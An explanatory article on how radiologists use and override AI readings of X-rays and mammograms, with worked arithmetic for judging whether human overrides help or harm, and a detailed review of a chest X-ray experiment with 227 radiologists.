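# When clinicians override AI readings of medical scans: measuring whether human oversight helps, and designing it

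## How scans are read with AI, and what an override is

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and report what they find to whoever is treating the patient. AI software now analyses many of these images too. Its output, the AI reading, may be a finding, a probability or a marked spot on the image. A clinician usually looks at the image as well and makes the final decision. If the clinician has seen the AI reading and decides differently, that decision is an override.

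Radiology has more AI software than any other branch of medicine. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, had listed 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,230 of them, or 76%, under radiology. An authorisation does not show that anyone uses the product. About a quarter of the 1,614 authorisations are for scanners and similar machines with AI built in.

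Surveys differ somewhat on how widely AI is used. In 2025, 75% of UK radiology departments reported using it, up from 69% a year earlier, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* (2026). The most common purpose, in 58% of departments, was to help radiologists spot features on scans. But a department can own a tool that few of its radiologists use, and HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* reports that 57% of the 708 radiologists who answered a worldwide survey do not use AI routinely. Most radiology AI supports a human reader. The trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) calls it a "co-pilot" and treats software that completes a diagnosis without a human as the exception.

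### One chest X-ray and one mammogram

A man comes to hospital with a fever, and the doctor treating him orders a chest X-ray, with a note that may name a suspected disease, list a single symptom or give no clinical information at all. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine as the background to an experiment with 227 radiologists. The experiment used CheXpert, an academic AI system that computes a probability for each of a list of conditions from the image. Say it gives 70% for an airspace opacity, a pale patch where the lung should look dark. The radiologist sees that number next to the image, looks for the patch, reads the note and the laboratory results, and judges how likely the condition is and whether the patient needs follow-up. The radiologist can adopt, adjust or ignore the 70%, which affects the patient's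 care only through the radiologist's report to the treating doctor.

Screening works differently, because the people who attend mostly feel well and very few of them have the disease. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women from the age of 50 for a mammogram every three years. The official guidance for England, *Breast screening* (2024), says two people must read each mammogram. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case usually goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to spare healthy women the tests. Across the five UK services in Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 4.0% of women were recalled. In the United States, a single radiologist normally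 reads each mammogram.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres to examine what happens when an AI system replaces the second reader. If the first reader sees nothing wrong but the AI marks a spot in the left breast, the case goes to arbitration, where a pair of readers can dismiss the mark. If the first reader and the AI both find nothing, the woman gets the all-clear without a second person looking at her mammogram. The number of ordinary human readings fell by half while the number of arbitrations rose by 53%, so a good part of the human work moved from reading mammograms to ruling on disagreements with the AI.

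### Where the AI can sit

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations and found that AI was used in several quite different roles. The AI's role determines which of its readings a human can overrule, and in which direction.

In the chest X-ray example above, the software displays marks or scores beside the image, and the radiologist reads with them in view (an assisted reading). The radiologist alone decides what to report, and can override the AI by dismissing a finding it flagged or by reporting one it did not flag.

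With AI as one of two independent readers, the software does have a vote, and a human normally arbitrates when the votes differ. Some researchers have simulated a version without arbitration, in which a positive call from either reader leads to a recall. Nobody can then overrule an AI alarm. In a German simulation that Sossavi and Roy's review includes, the rule found no more cancers than ordinary double reading and pushed recalls from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%. (That centre's recall rate was unusually high to begin with.)

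When AI is used as an extra reader, two people still read each scan, and the AI's reading is added after theirs. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested this in live screening of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Reviewers saw the AI reading only when the human readers had decided against a recall and the AI flagged the scan for one. This happened 1,345 times, and the reviewers rejected the flag in 1,290 of those cases. The AI in this design can add a recall but cannot cancel one, so clinicians can override it only by rejecting a flag.

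AI can also sort cases by risk before anyone reads them. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Other schemes clear the lowest-scoring examinations without any human reading. Among the studies in the review, such schemes cleared 20% to 70% of examinations this way, and some also recalled the highest-scoring women automatically.

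Those schemes are close to stand-alone AI, which decides without a clinician and so leaves no override to make. It is already on sale for a narrow task. ChestLink, a product for adult chest X-rays, signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist's reading and sends all others to the radiologists' worklist, according to the seller's product page, Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. In a Danish test covered by the trade site AuntMinnie, the software picked out 120 of 429 normal X-rays as safe to report automatically, or 7.8% of all the examinations. Breast screening may be next. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for autonomous reports on normal screens.

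### Right and wrong readings in numbers

Judging whether an override helped requires knowing the right answer. The reference standard is the best available evidence of that answer: a biopsy, a few years of follow-up or an expert panel's verdict. The table shows 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have the disease. An AI system reads every scan, and a clinician who sees the AI reading makes the final decision.

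| Patient (reference standard) | AI reading | Cases | Clinician agrees | Clinician overrides | Override is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Positive | 90 | 78 | 12 | Harmful |
| Diseased | Negative | 10 | 6 | 4 | Beneficial |
| Healthy | Positive | 90 | 40 | 50 | Beneficial |
| Healthy | Negative | 810 | 790 | 20 | Harmful |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive. For the AI it is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader calls negative. For the AI it is 810 out of 900, also 90%. An override is harmful if it replaces a correct AI reading with a wrong decision, and beneficial if it replaces a wrong AI reading with a correct decision.

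This clinician made 86 overrides, 54 beneficial and 32 harmful, which raised the number of correct decisions from 900 to 922. Specificity rose to 93%, but sensitivity fell to 82%, so eight more people with the disease went undiagnosed. Whether the review helped depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm.

The AI's calls in the table also depend on a threshold that somebody chose. Most systems produce a score, which counts as a positive call if it is above this threshold, known as the operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. AUC measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

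An AI can rank scans well and still flag too many of them because its threshold is set badly. Kelly and colleagues installed Google's mammography AI at two London screening services, without letting it affect anyone's care, using a threshold they had set on data from about seven years earlier. The AI called for recall in 11.3% and 12.3% of cases, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, and the team had to change the threshold after a couple of weeks. The AI was still ranking the women well, with an AUC of 0.98, as good as on the old data, but clinicians who rejected many of its early alarms would mostly have been right.

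The choice of reference standard changes the measured accuracy even more. The same team measured the AI's sensitivity at 91% when they counted only the cancers that screening found at the time. Sensitivity dropped to 54% when they followed the women for 39 months and added interval cancers, which come to light through symptoms between screening rounds, and next-round cancers, which are found at the following screen. If a panel dismisses an AI mark on the scan of a woman whose cancer appears two years later, the override counts as beneficial under the shorter standard but harmful under the longer one.

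Most of the conditions looked for on chest X-rays have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. "Correct" in their results therefore means "in line with the experts".

A clinician overrides an AI reading by seeing it and rejecting it. An arbitration panel that sees the AI's mark and dismisses it has overridden it, but a first reader who reaches a different conclusion without seeing the AI reading has not. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked over 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing AI for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive readings and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive readings, while others rejected hardly any. These figures show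 that overrides are common and that radiologists differ widely in how often they make them, but not whether the overrides were right.

### What the clinician knows and the AI does not

A radiologist can be right to override the AI because they have information it lacks, even if they read the image no better. CheXpert works from the image alone, while the radiologist may also have the patient's history, temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results and the treating doctor's note. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely, even though the image is the same. Developers find it hard to train software on such information, partly because US privacy law requires someone to review the written records by hand before anyone can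 share them.

In breast screening, the most useful extra information is often an earlier mammogram, because a spot that has looked the same for years worries a reader less than a new one. De Vries and colleagues report that 53.6% of the AI alarms that reviewers dismissed in the Scottish evaluation were dismissed because earlier images showed no notable change. Another 2.6% turned out to be scars or other traces of surgery. In cases with earlier images, Warren and colleagues' arbitrating readers said those images had changed their decision 60% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether the changes made the decisions better or worse. Readers in the NHS also learn of any lump or other symptom the woman mentioned at her appointment.

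Software can read a scan better than a clinician even without these facts. The European Society of Breast Imaging, in its *ESR Essentials* recommendations, cites a system that, without access to earlier mammograms, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. For an override to help, the clinician's additional knowledge has to be worth more than what the AI picks up and the clinician misses.

### The assumption that review can only help

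A human is "in the loop" when a person must review or confirm an AI output before it takes effect. Some rules require this, and elsewhere it is mostly a matter of custom. Both rest on the assumption that a person who can correct the AI can only improve its results.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that replacing radiologists with AI would be a mistake even if the AI found more nodules (small lumps) on chest CT scans. If the AI found 95% of nodules and radiologists found 90%, he said, the radiologists would still find some of the 5% that the AI missed.

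If an AI and a radiologist read scans containing 1,000 nodules and miss them independently, the AI might find 950. The radiologist would find 45 of the 50 that the AI missed, but would miss 95 of those it found. If she accepts every AI mark and adds her own finds, together they catch 995. If she adds her own finds but deletes every AI mark she cannot confirm, they catch 900, which is fewer than the AI alone. The difference comes entirely from how she treats the marks she would not have made herself. Accepting every mark also increases false alarms, as the German simulation suggests.

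Suppose a radiologist reasoned ideally and knew exactly how reliable she and the AI each were, and how often both were wrong on the same scans. Seeing the AI reading could not make her results worse on average, because she could always ignore it. Her review could not make the AI's results worse on average either, judged by her own weighing of misses against false alarms, because she could always sign off the AI reading unchanged. She would override the AI only when her other evidence made that the better choice. Some of those overrides would still be wrong, but over many patients she would do at least as well as either she or the AI would alone.

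A real radiologist has only a rough idea of any of those quantities. She may give a sound AI reading too little weight, give a faulty one too much, or count the same shadow twice, once as her own observation and once as the AI's. If she makes any of these errors, the guarantee no longer holds, and extra information can make her decisions worse. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the AI readings did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

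Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote that paper, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued that AI systems and radiologists should have separate roles. In a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar said, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves."

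## Measuring whether the clinician's last word helps or harms

A hospital can find out whether its clinicians know when to trust the AI by comparing three sets of decisions on the same scans: those clinicians make without AI, those that follow from the AI readings alone, and those clinicians make with the AI readings in view. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets out the statistics for this comparison. Its data came from judges' bail decisions, but the method suits any yes-or-no decision.

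Comparing clinicians' readings with and without AI shows whether the AI helps them, but measuring whether their last word helps requires comparing their assisted readings with the AI alone. The two answers can differ. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists read children's X-rays for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. When they could see the AI reading, their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, while their sensitivity changed little, from 49.7% to 47.6%. The AI therefore helped them, but on its own it had a sensitivity and specificity of 81.7%. Compared with the AI alone, the radiologists' assisted readings were 34 percentage points lower in sensitivity and 11 points higher in specificity.

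*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones break easily. Seven radiologists read 107 X-ray examinations, then read them again in a new order at least eight weeks later, with the AI's marks on the images. The AI alone was right in 74.8% of examinations, the radiologists alone in 83.4%, and the radiologists with AI in 90.7%.

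### Sorting the disagreements

If the final decision matches the AI reading, both are right or both are wrong, so the case makes no difference to the comparison between them. Everything the last word changes is in the disagreements. They fall into four groups, according to who was right and whether the patient had the disease:

Net effect = (missed disease the clinician found − true disease the clinician dismissed) + *w* × (false alarms the clinician cancelled − false alarms the clinician added)

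This is beneficial minus harmful overrides, with false alarms weighted by *w*, the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the harm of one missed case. If *w* is 1, the formula counts correct decisions gained or lost. The clinician in the earlier table of 1,000 invented patients missed eight more sick people than the AI and raised 30 fewer false alarms, a net effect of −8 + 30*w*. That clinician did net harm if a missed case is more than 3.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

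In the study by Pauling and colleagues, the average radiologist with AI missed 3.7 fewer examinations with a fracture than the AI alone did, and raised 13.3 fewer false alarms. The radiologist's last word therefore helped in this study, however much weight is given to misses relative to false alarms.

When the weight does matter, somebody has to choose it, and people will disagree. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest finding the weight at which the conclusion changes, then asking which weights the data can rule out. Health economists try to set the weight directly by putting all outcomes on one scale. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* did this for UK breast screening, using years of life adjusted for health and valuing each at £20,000. Adding AI to two human readers produced the largest health gain per woman but was not cost-effective. Whether a human reading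 helps can therefore depend on whether the scale includes its cost.

The four groups show the result of the overrides but not how the clinician arrived at them. For that, the clinician has to record a reading before seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, list all eight combinations of first decision, AI advice and final decision. The four in which the clinician and the AI start out disagreeing are the most informative:

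| Clinician's first reading | AI reading | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Harmful override |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the clinician |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the clinician |

The last row never appears in a log of overrides, because the clinician ended up agreeing with the AI. A hospital that counts only overrides will miss every case in which a clinician abandoned a correct reading for the AI's wrong one. The table can also be used to calculate how often clinicians who start out wrong accept a correct AI reading, and how often clinicians who start out right resist a wrong one. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first decision. However, 20 of the 22 used lay people or novices, so the experiments are a better guide to method than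 to what radiologists do.

### A worked example from Budapest

Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, studied emergency X-rays at Semmelweis University. In February 2024, radiologists there could send an X-ray to BoneView, a commercial fracture detector, and look at its output before finishing their report. They could also ignore it. The team later compared the AI's output and the final reports with the reading of a specialist in bone and muscle imaging.

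Of the 1,143 cases, 567 were fractures. A patient with three fractures counted as three cases, and a patient with none counted as one case per examination. The AI was right in 1,075 cases and the radiologists in 1,067. They disagreed in 144 cases. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed.

The remaining figures are calculated from those published counts. Fractures account for 94 of the disagreements, which leaves 50 on cases without a fracture. The radiologists were right eight fewer times than the AI overall but 20 fewer times on fractures, so they must have been right 12 more times on the other cases. That means the radiologists were right in 31 of those 50 disagreements and the AI in 19.

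| Reference standard | AI right, radiologist wrong | Radiologist right, AI wrong | Effect of the final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 57 | 37 | 20 more missed fractures |
| No fracture | 19 | 31 | 12 fewer false alarms |
| All cases | 76 | 68 | 8 more errors |

The net effect is −20 + 12*w*. The clinician's final word led to 20 more missed fractures and 12 fewer false alarms, so it did net harm if a missed fracture is more than 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would consider it much worse than that. Gurabi and colleagues note that trauma care often accepts extra false alarms in order to miss fewer fractures.

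### How sure is that result?

These splits are not very strong evidence. If the AI and the radiologists were equally good at finding the disputed fractures, a split at least as uneven as 57 to 37 would still occur about one time in twenty (p = 0.049). The 31 to 19 split on false alarms is weaker evidence (p is about 0.12 by the same test). The overall split of 76 to 68 is no evidence of a difference, since chance alone would produce one at least as uneven more than half the time.

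The conclusion is even less certain when the two rows are combined. If a false alarm is a fifth as bad as a missed fracture, the net effect is −17.6, with a 95% interval of roughly −37 to +2. Harm is more likely, but the data don't exclude a small benefit. A hospital auditing its own overrides would want many more than 144 disagreements.

Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every fracture as independent when several may belong to one patient. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem on a larger scale, with 1,760 double readings from only 220 women. It used a regression that accounts for similarity between readings of the same woman.

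Counting patients instead of fractures removes most of the effect. Gurabi and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.5% per patient for both the AI and the radiologists. Their percentages imply that the radiologists missed two more patients with a fracture than the AI did and raised two fewer false alarms. The gap shrinks from 20 fractures to two patients, which suggests that many of the disputed fractures were in people whose radiologist had reported another fracture. The 20 missed fractures therefore do not represent 20 people sent home untreated, although a second broken bone can still need treatment.

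The choice of what to count can reverse a study's result. Pauling and colleagues found that AI raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 87.9% to 91.9% when the study counted examinations with at least one fracture, but lowered it from 79.9% to 77.1% when it counted individual fractures.

### Disagreements that were never overrides

At Semmelweis nobody recorded whether the radiologists had looked at the AI reading, so some of the 144 disagreements are simply two separate opinions.

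In November 2023, before the radiologists had access to the AI, the study team collected another 1,174 cases and ran the software on them afterwards. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 182 cases, none of which can have been overrides. Among the disagreements where there was no fracture, the radiologists were right in 30 and the AI in 18 (again a calculation), which is almost the same split as in February. At least on false alarms, then, the February radiologists behaved much like radiologists who had never seen the AI. The February figures are a fair measure of what happens when a hospital makes AI optional, but poor evidence of what radiologists do with an AI reading they have looked at.

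The radiologists' sensitivity barely changed between the two months, from 89% to 90%, while the AI's own sensitivity rose from 87.8% to 93.5%. Gurabi and colleagues take the AI's rise as a sign that the algorithm had become more robust, but they name only one version of the software. A different mix of fractures is a likelier explanation than chance or a better algorithm, and if the mix changed, comparing the months cannot isolate the effect of access to AI.

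*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* used a better design, switching the AI on and off on alternate days in a children's emergency service. Physicians' readings needed correcting the next day in 15 of 262 examinations with AI (5.7%) and 35 of 405 without it (8.6%), a difference that chance could explain. Where clinicians or circumstances decide which cases get AI, analysts can reweight the groups to make them more alike. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reweighted its groups for the set of readers and the AI's own prediction. Reweighting can adjust only for recorded differences. For overrides specifically, the easiest improvement is to log whether the clinician opened the AI reading before signing the report.

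### Reference standards that favour one side

*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* used the radiologists' own reports as the reference standard, so the radiologists were always counted as correct and every fracture that only the AI found was counted as a false alarm. The researchers knew this and checked 11 selected disagreements against CT scans, enough to illustrate the problem but too few to correct for it.

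The Semmelweis standard was independent of the reports, but it rested on one expert who worked without clinical information. The reporting radiologist may have known where the patient had pain. If that knowledge led to a correct report of a faint fracture that the expert couldn't see on the image alone, the table counts the report as a radiologist's error. In the study by Pauling and colleagues, the two consultants who set the standard knew why each child had come and what earlier images showed, but the seven test readers knew neither. The readers therefore lacked information that might justify an override.

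A study also needs a rule for counting doubtful readings. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity*, by Gurabi and colleagues, counted every "doubt" as positive. Radiologists in the study called 160 of 197 hip fractures positive and 22 doubtful, and missed 15. Their sensitivity is 92% if doubtful readings count as positive and 81% if they count as negative.

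An AI can also flag the right patient but mark the wrong place on the scan. The mammography AI that Kelly and colleagues tested flagged 25.0% of the women who later developed an interval cancer, but only 58.1% of those flags marked the lesion. A reader who dismisses a mark on harmless tissue has judged that mark correctly, but if the woman has a cancer elsewhere in the breast, recalling her might have led to its discovery.

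### Disease that nobody looked for

If the AI flags a scan but the readers send the woman home, she doesn't get a biopsy, and any cancer she has may stay hidden for years. Counting only the cancers found at screening therefore favours the readers, because their suspicions decided who got tested.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be. The study ran an AI on 249,402 Danish screening examinations and compared it with the first human reader. Among cancers found at screening, the AI caught 1,166 and the first readers 1,252. Among interval cancers over the next two years, the AI caught 126 and the first readers 39. Including these follow-up cancers erases the AI's 86-cancer deficit, bringing the totals to 1,292 for the AI and 1,291 for the first readers.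 Warren and colleagues likewise found later cancers among the AI recalls that arbitrators had overruled.

Randomisation partly solves this problem. If a service randomly chooses which readers' cases come with an AI reading, both groups should contain the same amount of cancer. Each extra cancer found in one group then means one fewer missed, even if nobody knows the total missed. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the equivalent result for bail, where outcomes are missing for people who are detained rather than let go, because a court learns how people behave on release only if it releases them. Randomisation can't show exactly how well AI would do alone, because nobody acts on the AI's disputed calls, so the data give only an upper and a lower limit on its performance.

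### Thresholds, and test sets full of disease

The two London screening services found that a badly set threshold can make a good AI look over-cautious. Kühl and colleagues addressed this by setting the AI's threshold twice, once to match the first readers' sensitivity and once to match their specificity. When matched on specificity, the AI and the first readers had indistinguishable accuracy, although they found different cancers. Without such matching, a table of overrides partly reflects where the AI's threshold was set.

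The share of diseased cases in the test set matters even more. Researchers usually add diseased cases, because a realistic screening sample would need thousands of normal mammograms to include a few dozen cancers. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, used 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Their four consultants disagreed with the AI in 319 of 2,000 readings. On cancers, the AI was right 157 times and the consultants 66. On women without cancer, the AI was right 17 times and the consultants 79. (The paper does not state whether the consultants had seen the AI reading, so these may not be overrides.)

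In that set, siding with the consultants misses 91 more cancers and avoids 62 false alarms, which looks like a bad trade-off. At the same rates, among 1,000 women of whom six have cancer, a realistic figure for screening, it would miss about half a cancer more and still avoid about 62 false alarms. The break-even point rises from 0.7 false alarms per missed cancer to about 110. A reasonable person could now prefer the consultants, although only the mix of patients has changed.

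That arithmetic assumes that clinicians read the same way in a test as at work, and they probably don't. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a US hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, they missed 12% of them. Half the cases in that session had cancer, and no patient's care was at stake. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The experiment can't separate the effect of frequent cancers from that of an artificial setting, though Evans and colleagues doubt that radiologists try harder in a laboratory than with real patients.

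Readers who expect cancer are more likely to report it, so a laboratory study may well understate how often clinicians dismiss correct AI alarms at work, and may also overstate how often they raise false alarms. When Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their results to six cancers per 1,000, the recall rate was 16.8% even with a human as first reader, about four times the rate in the UK services described earlier. Some researchers tell readers about the enrichment so they don't have to guess, as *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* did with its equal numbers of malignant and benign cases. Goh and colleagues did not. Neither choice recreates ordinary screening, where a morning's list may contain no cancer.

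## What happened when radiologists were given AI readings

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, first released in 2023 and revised in August 2026, is one of the most detailed tests of what radiologists do with an AI reading. The 227 radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals, none of whom had an earlier X-ray for comparison. Along with the image, radiologists saw the probabilities from CheXpert, the clinical history (the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither. For each condition, they used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it. Unless the condition was clearly absent, they also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

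Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so comparing one group that has AI with another that doesn't would take a very large number of them. Agarwal and colleagues mostly compared radiologists with themselves instead, in three different ways:

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once, 15 in each of the four conditions | No patient read both with and without AI |
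| 2 | 33 | 60 patients four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without AI and then with it | A second look might change the reading anyway |

The three designs gave similar results. Memory doesn't seem to have been a problem in the second design, because seeing an AI reading in an earlier session did not make a radiologist's later readings closer to it.

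Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and those in the second design worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used radiology AI before. Before starting, they saw how CheXpert had performed against radiologists in earlier research, looked at its output for 50 example X-rays and had to pass a short quiz. In a survey afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate. Some participants could win a $120 bonus for accurate readings, but this made no detectable difference. Participants also agreed with the experts about as often as did the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results.

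### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The reference standard counts a finding as present if the five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. A radiologist's error is the distance between the probability they gave and the reference standard, scored as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Giving a 30% probability to a finding that is absent is therefore an error of 0.30.

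Radiologists' average error was 0.226 when they had only the image. Clinical history cut it by 4.0%. The AI reading had no clear effect. The estimate is a slight increase in error, but the data are compatible with anything from about 2% less error to 5% more. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI reading.

The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since seeing its probability reduced the gap between it and their own by 18.3%. The AI was also accurate enough to be useful, with an AUC of 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal reader who combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's would reach an AUC of 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. On average, though, the radiologists were no more accurate when they saw the AI's probability.

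The result is slightly more favourable to AI assistance on a different measure. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, turned the same radiologists' probabilities into yes-or-no answers on all 15 findings that had an AI reading. Their accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. The average effect is small on both measures but may not be exactly zero.

### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

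The average effect was near zero because benefits and harms cancelled out. When the AI's estimated probability of a finding was below 20%, radiologists who saw the estimate were more accurate than those who did not. When the estimate was in the middle of the range, seeing it made radiologists less accurate and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up.

Radiologists who saw AI probabilities between 20% and 60% raised their own estimates on average and became less accurate. For example, if the AI gives a 45% probability of an opacity in a patient who has none, that number carries little information, and a radiologist who would have said 15% on their own has little reason to change their estimate. An ideal reasoner could not lose accuracy this way. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss to radiologists giving the AI reading too little weight while also treating it as independent of what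 they had seen themselves.

The team also sorted cases by what the radiologist had thought without AI. The AI reading helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Some of that harm would probably appear even if the AI reading were useless, because anyone's readings vary a little from one occasion to the next. A radiologist who gives an unusually low probability the first time will tend to give a higher one the second time, which counts as getting worse if the patient doesn't have the finding. Sorting cases by the AI's probability avoids this, because that probability is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

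### What this says about the last word

Judging the last word means comparing the assisted radiologists with the AI alone, and the result depended on how confident the AI was:

| AI's probability of the finding | Effect of showing it to the radiologist | AI alone against radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Helped | AI alone was more accurate |
| Middle of the range | Harmed | Radiologist was more accurate |
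| Above 80% | Unclear, too few patients | Unclear, too few patients |

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its reading helped the radiologists, but they would have done even better by adopting it unchanged. When the AI was uncertain, involving a radiologist was useful, and radiologists were more accurate if they didn't see the AI's reading. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

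This is good evidence against the assumption that a radiologist's review can only improve a confident negative AI reading. It is much weaker evidence about confident positive readings, because so few patients had one. The experiment therefore offers little guidance for a rule on whether clinicians may dismiss a confident positive reading, which is the override that can leave a cancer untreated.

The table also measures the accuracy of probability estimates. If a patient doesn't have a finding and the AI puts its probability at 4% while the radiologist puts it at 12%, the AI is more accurate, but neither estimate would normally lead to treatment. Some of the AI's advantage on confident negatives must come from harmless differences like this, so the table doesn't show how many overrides were harmful.

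### How much depends on this AI and these experts

The claim that the AI beat 78% of radiologists depends heavily on the reference standard. If the standard is the average reading of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of them. That standard favours the radiologists, because any mistake most of them share counts as correct. A fairer test uses only the cases where the five specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%, and on those the AI beat 61% of radiologists. The result also varied by finding, with the AI beating 89% of radiologists on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but only 42% on oedema (fluid in the lungs).

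The average effect of showing the AI reading also depends on the standard used to measure error. For radiologists without the clinical history, it ranges from a 3% reduction in error, if the specialists' average probability is used directly as the standard, to a 9% increase, if the standard is what other participants thought from the image alone. The second figure is somewhat biased against the AI, since a radiologist who moves away from their colleagues' unaided opinion will usually score worse by that standard, even when the AI was right. Agarwal and colleagues found under several standards that AI readings helped when they were confidently negative and hurt when they were uncertain, so this pattern is more reliable than either average.

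CheXpert, which dates from 2019, showed the radiologists a list of probabilities without marking anything on the image, so they could not check what it had detected. They used sliders instead of writing reports, their answers did not affect any patient's care, and they had no chance to learn from experience when the AI tended to be wrong. Radiologists might respond differently to a newer system that marks its findings, and might use it differently after months of working with it, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

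### Who benefits

With AI, 48% of the radiologists improved on average across their cases. Even if AI made no difference to anyone, about half would appear to improve by chance, so that figure alone doesn't show that some radiologists are good at using AI and others bad.

A follow-up analysis in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 found larger differences between 140 of the radiologists than chance would explain. Rajpurkar, who also worked on this analysis, says of the radiologists in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that "some are helped while others are hurt by it." He wants AI assistance tailored to the individual.

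Nobody knows how to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI. In the analysis, years of experience, specialisation in the chest and previous use of AI did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained. Accuracy without AI did not predict it either, which is surprising because less accurate radiologists have more room to improve. Many hospitals would presumably give those radiologists the AI first.

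Weaker readers appear to gain more when an analyst measures skill and improvement on the same patients, because of the chance variation described earlier. The 2024 analysis avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. A hospital that wants to know which of its radiologists benefit should do the same.

The AI's accuracy on the case mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error slightly. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Only 371 readings involved an AI error that large, but they suggest radiologists can't be relied on to spot even the AI's worst mistakes.

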